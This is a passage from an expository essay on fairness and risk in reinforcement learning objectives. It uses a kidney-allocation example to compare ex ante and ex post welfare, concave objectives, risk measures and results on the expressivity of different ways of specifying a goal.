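*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) develops this idea for any convex set of permitted average results. Its method repeatedly adjusts the weights on several rewards, uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find a good policy for the current weights, and stores that policy. The result is a mixed policy, which picks one of the stored policies at random. In the hospital example, each stored policy always favours one particular patient, so keeping only the last policy would eliminate the lottery.

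### Scoring people's expected returns

A designer who dislikes sharp limits can give each person a separate return, G₁ for Anna and G₂ for Ben, and combine the two with a concave function f. Concavity means that the score of an average is at least as high as the average of the scores. The designer then has to decide whether to apply f before or after averaging over the possible histories:

f(E[G₁], E[G₂]) or E[f(G₁, G₂)].

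These correspond to the ex ante and ex post formulas for social welfare. If f is the minimum, the scores for the kidney are:

| Policy | Minimum of the expected returns | Expected minimum return |
|---|---|---|
| Always give it to Anna | 0 | 0 |
| Always give it to Ben | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a private coin | 0.5 | 0 |

The right-hand column is an expected utility, so it can't be higher for the toss than for both gifts. The middle column can be, even without a record of the toss. It is also the same for any two procedures that give the patients the same chances, unlike a reward for recorded coin tosses.

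Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, study the same contrast in the problem of where to put a shared facility. Suppose two people live 2 kilometres apart and a coin decides which of them gets a bus stop at the door. Each walks 1 kilometre on average, so the largest expected walk is 1. But one of them always walks 2 kilometres, so the expected largest walk is 2. A stop halfway between them scores 1 on both measures. The first measure treats the coin and the halfway stop as equally good, although with the halfway stop nobody has to walk 2 kilometres. A designer who scores expected returns in this way will get fair lotteries, but will also get lotteries in cases where people could have shared the good equally for certain.

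Barak and Talgam-Cohen also require that nobody can shorten their expected walk by lying about where they live. If everyone lives along one road, choosing the leftmost or rightmost home with equal probability meets this condition and minimizes the largest expected walk. For the expected largest walk, the best method that meets the condition guarantees only 1.5 times the minimum. In two dimensions, their method keeps the largest expected walk within 1.598 times the minimum, and they prove that no such method can guarantee less than about 1.605 times the minimum for the expected largest walk. As the number of dimensions grows, the best guarantee on either measure approaches 2 times the minimum, which a designer can achieve by letting one person choose.

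The minimum is an extreme choice of f, because it ignores everyone except the worst-off person. A popular alternative in machine learning is the generalized Gini function, which economists first used to measure income inequality. It sorts people from worst off to best off and takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the worst off. With weights of ¾ and ¼, the toss scores 0.5 and a gift to either patient scores 0.25. Buchak's rule produced the same weights behind the veil of ignorance, but here they apply to expected returns instead of final outcomes.

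*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends the function on the grounds that it rises when someone gets more and no one gets less, doesn't depend on which person gets which amount, and favors a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one as long as the recipient doesn't end up better off than the giver. The designer still has to choose the weights. Equal weights give Harsanyi's total, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives the minimum.

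Another option is to maximize

log(x + c) + log(y + c),

where x and y are Anna's and Ben's expected returns and c is a positive constant. This is the logarithm of a product, so it ranks policies as the geometric formula does, with c setting the zero point. If Anna would gain 1 and Ben g, the best chance for Anna is ½ + c(1 − g)/(2g), up to a maximum of 1. The table compares two values of c with the 40 percent minimum.

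| Ben's gain | Anna's chance, c = 0.1 | Anna's chance, c = 1 | Anna's chance, 40% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | any from 40% to 60% |
| 0.85 | 50.9% | 58.8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 100% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 100% | 60% |

The logarithmic objective has an advantage over a fixed minimum because it responds to the size of Ben's gain, but its results depend heavily on c. With c = 0.1, Ben gets a 30 percent chance even when Anna would gain five times as much, while with c = 1 he gets no chance once she would gain twice as much. The objective also gives Anna slightly better odds when she would gain slightly more, so exactly equal odds for nearly equal claims require a different formula.

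### Training on a reward that keeps changing

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can still do most of the computation for objectives like these. The method uses a policy's occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy is expected to visit each state and take each action there. If later rewards are discounted, later visits are too. In the case of a single kidney, the measure contains only Anna's and Ben's chances of receiving it.

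Each person's expected return is a linear function of the occupancy measure, because it is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the expected frequency of earning it. If the agent chooses between two policies at random at the start, its occupancy measure is the average of theirs, weighted by the probability of choosing each, so the set of achievable measures is convex. Any local maximum of a concave objective on a convex set is also a global maximum.

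To find the maximum, the Frank–Wolfe method repeatedly calculates how fast the objective would rise with each entry of the occupancy measure and uses these rates as rewards. Finding the next policy is then a standard reinforcement learning problem, as *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains.

Suppose the objective is log(x + 0.1) + log(y + 0.1) and the starting policy always gives the kidney to Anna, so x = 1 and y = 0.

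1. The rate for Anna is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. The rate for Ben is 1/(0 + 0.1) = 10.
2. With rewards of 0.91 for choosing Anna and 10 for choosing Ben, the best policy always chooses Ben.
3. The method mixes this policy with the first one. The objective is about −2.21 for either policy alone, and it reaches its highest value, about −1.02, when the mixture is even.
4. At the even mixture both rates are 1/0.6, or about 1.67. No policy can earn more than the current one with these rewards, so the method stops.

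A common version uses a fixed schedule of step sizes instead of finding the best mixture. In this example, Anna's chance then goes from 100 percent to 0, 67, 33, 60 and 40 percent, and the swings around 50 percent keep shrinking.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves that no fixed Markov reward can express goals of this general kind. It recasts the problem as a game in which one player chooses policies and the other chooses rewards, and shows that many existing algorithms, including methods for constrained problems, are special cases of this approach. In the hospital, the player choosing rewards would raise the reward for helping whichever patient has had the smaller chance so far.

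At every step of training, the agent maximizes an ordinary expected reward, and each policy it learns could satisfy independence. The violation comes from the procedure that changes the reward and mixes the resulting policies. A designer who wants Diamond's preference can therefore use an existing kind of learning algorithm, but has to keep both the changes to the reward and the mixing.

The hospital also has to stop the agent from optimizing again after the draw, or it will want another toss, like Machina's mother.

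### Recent work on fair learning

Machine learning researchers disagree on whether to apply f before or after taking expectations. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes earlier work for maximizing expected welfare and argues that only the welfare of expected returns guarantees fair treatment. The paper calls the welfare of expected returns a "trajectory-level property", but it is a property of the whole policy. If each trajectory had its own score, maximizing the expected score would just be maximizing expected utility. The claim about fair treatment is also too strong. Expected welfare doesn't protect people's chances, but it does protect them from very unequal results, which an ex post egalitarian would call fair treatment.

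*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also applies the minimum, the generalized Gini function and the product to expected returns, which in that paper belong to several programs that learn together. In other work on "fairness across objectives", the returns may stand for goals such as speed and low fuel use. The mathematics is the same, but a goal such as low fuel use has no claim to an equal chance, so success on such problems is little evidence of whether a method treats people fairly.

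*FairDICE* (2025) trains agents from a fixed set of past decisions instead of by trial and error, which is how a hospital would probably have to train one. It measures welfare with a family of functions that has a parameter α. Values near 0 give the total, α = 1 gives the product, and very large values approach the minimum. Its objective balances welfare against the risk of straying from the recorded decisions. In tests on randomly generated environments and a small four-room maze, FairDICE matched the results of a method that maximizes a weighted sum of returns, but it found the weights itself.

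One of its three measures of success is Jain's index, which for two people is

(R₁ + R₂)² / (2(R₁² + R₂²)).

The index is 1 when both returns are equal and ½ when one person gets everything. Averaging Anna's and Ben's returns over many private tosses and then computing the index gives a result close to 1. Computing the index after each toss and then averaging gives exactly ½, the same as always choosing Anna. A reported fairness score is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter also reports the order of these steps.

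### Fair in one episode or over many

An episode is one complete run of the agent in its environment, such as the allocation of one kidney. Expected returns describe the average over infinitely many episodes, but a hospital has only a limited number of kidneys. Suppose it tosses a fair coin to decide whether each kidney goes to the North or South ward. The table gives the average share of the kidneys that goes to whichever ward ends up with fewer.

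| Number of kidneys | Average share of the less fortunate ward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 37.7% |
| 100 | 46.0% |

The minimum of the expected returns is 50 percent in every row. If the same wards come back every week and the hospital cares about their totals, this number is too high for small n, and strict alternation is better than tossing a coin. Mirco Mutti and colleagues have studied concave and convex objectives over a limited number of trials.

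Patients differ from wards because Ben won't be back next week for his share. If he had no chance of this kidney, it doesn't help him that the next patient in his bed will get one. Fairness to patients therefore depends on their chances within a single episode, and an average over episodes can make an unfair rule look fair.

Suppose two patients occupy beds 1 and 2, and the agent always gives the kidney to the richer one. If the richer patient is equally likely to be in either bed, each bed has an expected return of 0.5. Any objective that treats the beds alike and rewards equal expected returns will give this policy a perfect score, even though the poorer patient never has a chance. Such an objective counts the random assignment of patients to beds as if it were a fair coin toss for the kidney.

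The designer can prevent this by calculating expected returns separately for each pair of patients, applying f to each pair's returns, and then averaging the results. If f is the minimum, always favouring the richer patient then scores 0, while a fair coin toss scores 0.5. But the designer has to decide which facts about the patients to hold fixed, and so from what point to calculate their chances. Harsanyi's comparison with the lottery of birth raised the same question. If the agent can see a patient's income, treating that income as one more random draw is a weak justification for basing the choice on it.

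### Risk measures on the total return

Many researchers have changed the training objective to control risk rather than to promote fairness. The agent receives a single total return, and the objective depends on the whole distribution of that return, not just its average. One widely used objective is conditional value at risk, the average return in the worst cases, such as the worst 1 percent.

Objectives of this kind can express Allais-type attitudes. Take the four flood plans and count each 100 lives saved as 1. Let the score be half the average return plus half the average over the worst 1 percent of cases:

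| Plan | Average return | Worst 1 percent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.39 | 0 | 0.695 |
| C | 0.11 | 0 | 0.055 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

A ranks above B, and D above C. The score is a form of rank-dependent utility in which half the weight falls on the last percentage point of probability, from 99% to 100%.

Like risk-weighting, these objectives don't favor a coin toss that gives Ben a chance over giving the kidney directly to Anna. If the return is 1 whichever patient gets the kidney, both options give a return of 1 for certain, so every risk measure scores them equally. To distinguish Anna's chance from Ben's, the designer needs a separate return for each patient.

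Bellman's recursion, the standard method of planning, can also fail when the objective is a risk measure. The recursion starts with the last decision, stores the best action and its value for each state, and then works backwards using only the stored values. Suppose the agent in the flood has learned that the ticket is one of the first eleven, and must choose between saving 100 people for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of saving 500. Under the score in the table, the safe choice is better if the other 89 tickets would have saved 100 people, and the gamble is better if they would have saved nobody. The state is the same in both cases, so the recursion can't store one action that is best in both.

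Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the recursion can exactly handle only objectives with two properties. The objective must satisfy independence, so that the best choice in one branch doesn't depend on the others. Adding the same amount to every possible return must also not reverse a ranking, so that the best choice doesn't depend on the reward collected so far.

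An example from Bowling and colleagues shows why the second property matters. An agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If its objective is the average return minus k times the variance, always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.25k. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so it scores 1, which is better when k is above 2. But the agent can do this only if it remembers the first reward.

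Recording the first reward solves that planning problem, but ranking lotteries by average and variance still violates independence. The variance of a mixture includes an extra term for the gap between the averages of its parts. With k = 1, a certain return of 1 and an even chance of 1 or 3 both score 1, but an even mixture of these lotteries scores only 0.75. The variance penalty therefore counts against mixing, the opposite of Diamond's preference.

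For problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, Marthe and colleagues prove that the only continuous objectives the recursion can optimize exactly are those that rank returns in the same way as

(1/λ) log E[exp(λG)],

where G is the return, or as the plain average, which the formula approaches as λ goes to 0. Negative values of λ make the agent cautious and positive values make it seek risk. With λ = −1, an even chance of 0 or 2 is worth about 0.57, and an even chance of 10 or 12 is worth about 10.57. The agent's caution is the same however much reward it has already collected.

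The exponential formula satisfies independence, so it can't produce the Allais choices. For any continuous objective that does produce them, there is therefore at least one such problem that the recursion doesn't solve exactly. The theorem doesn't cover the median, which isn't continuous in the required sense, but the recursion fails for the median too because the median violates independence. Discounting makes planning harder, because the planner then has to change λ at every step.

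Marthe and colleagues discuss two ways around the problem. One is to add the running total of rewards to the state, which makes it feasible to optimize conditional value at risk but takes much more computation. The other is distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of just its average. It can exactly optimize only objectives that ordinary recursion can also optimize, but it can estimate many others.

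One test of the estimates used a chain of 70 steps, each equally likely to give a reward of 0 or 1, with 1,000 points representing each distribution. The bound on the error in the distribution was 2.45, for a return between 0 and 70, and the actual error was about half that. For the average over the worst 10 percent of cases, the bound is ten times higher. The bound grows with the square of the number of steps, so long tasks need a much finer approximation. These errors arise in evaluating a given policy, and an accurate evaluation doesn't guarantee that the recursion will find the best policy.

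### Which objectives can express more

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive exact conditions for when a single Markov reward can express three kinds of goals: goals with several objectives, risk-sensitive goals, and "modal" goals, which concern what is possible as well as what happens. They find that for most goals of each kind, no such reward exists.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* extends the comparison to 17 ways of specifying a goal. One is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Four of them matter most for the kidney, listed here from least to most expressive:

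| Type of objective | Can it rank a private toss above both gifts? |
|---|---|
| Expected sum of a Markov reward | No |
| Expected value of any function of the history | No |
| Any function of several expected returns | Yes |
| Any ranking of lists of expected returns | Yes |

Allowing f to depend on several returns does not expand the second type, because E[f(G)] is still the expected value of a function of the history. The third type includes the minimum chance, the generalized Gini function and the logarithmic objective. The fourth type adds rankings that no single number can represent, such as one that puts medical benefit first and uses fairness only to break ties.

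The third type can reproduce the second, including ex post welfare functions, if the designer may use a separate reward function for every possible transition between states, which would be impractical in a large environment. The result also assumes that the agent's choice depends only on the current state. Suppose the state records the week but not which ward got the first kidney. Tossing a coin each week then has the same occupancy measure as tossing once and alternating, because each ward has a half chance every week under both policies. But over two weeks, alternating always gives both wards a kidney, while weekly tosses do so only half the time. A function of the occupancy measure can distinguish the two policies only if the state also records the first recipient.

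More expressive objectives are not always better for training. The same paper says that the most expressive ones are probably intractable in general, and it does not assess how hard the others are to optimize. Concave functions of a few expected returns are a good compromise for the hospital, because they can favour the toss and can be optimized with the method of changing rewards.

In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) considers a designer whose only goal is to separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. Minimum values for several expected returns can separate the two groups exactly when no unacceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of acceptable ones. A minimum for a single expected return is enough only if no mixture of acceptable policies has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of unacceptable ones. Miura notes that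 such goals can violate independence.

If a fair toss between Anna and Ben is acceptable but giving directly to either is not, setting a minimum chance for each person can permit the toss and rule out both direct gifts. A minimum on a single expected return can't do this, because the toss's expected return is the average of the two gifts' returns, so at least one gift does as well as the toss. No set of minimums on expected returns can permit both gifts and rule out the toss, because if both gifts meet every minimum, the toss does too.

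In the two-ward example, requiring an expected total of at least one kidney for each ward permits sending one kidney to each, in either order, and forbids always sending both to the same ward. But it also permits a coin toss that sends both kidneys to North or both to South, since each ward's expected total is still one. To forbid the toss, the designer has to limit the probability that a ward ends up with nothing, and the agent's state must include which ward received the first kidney.
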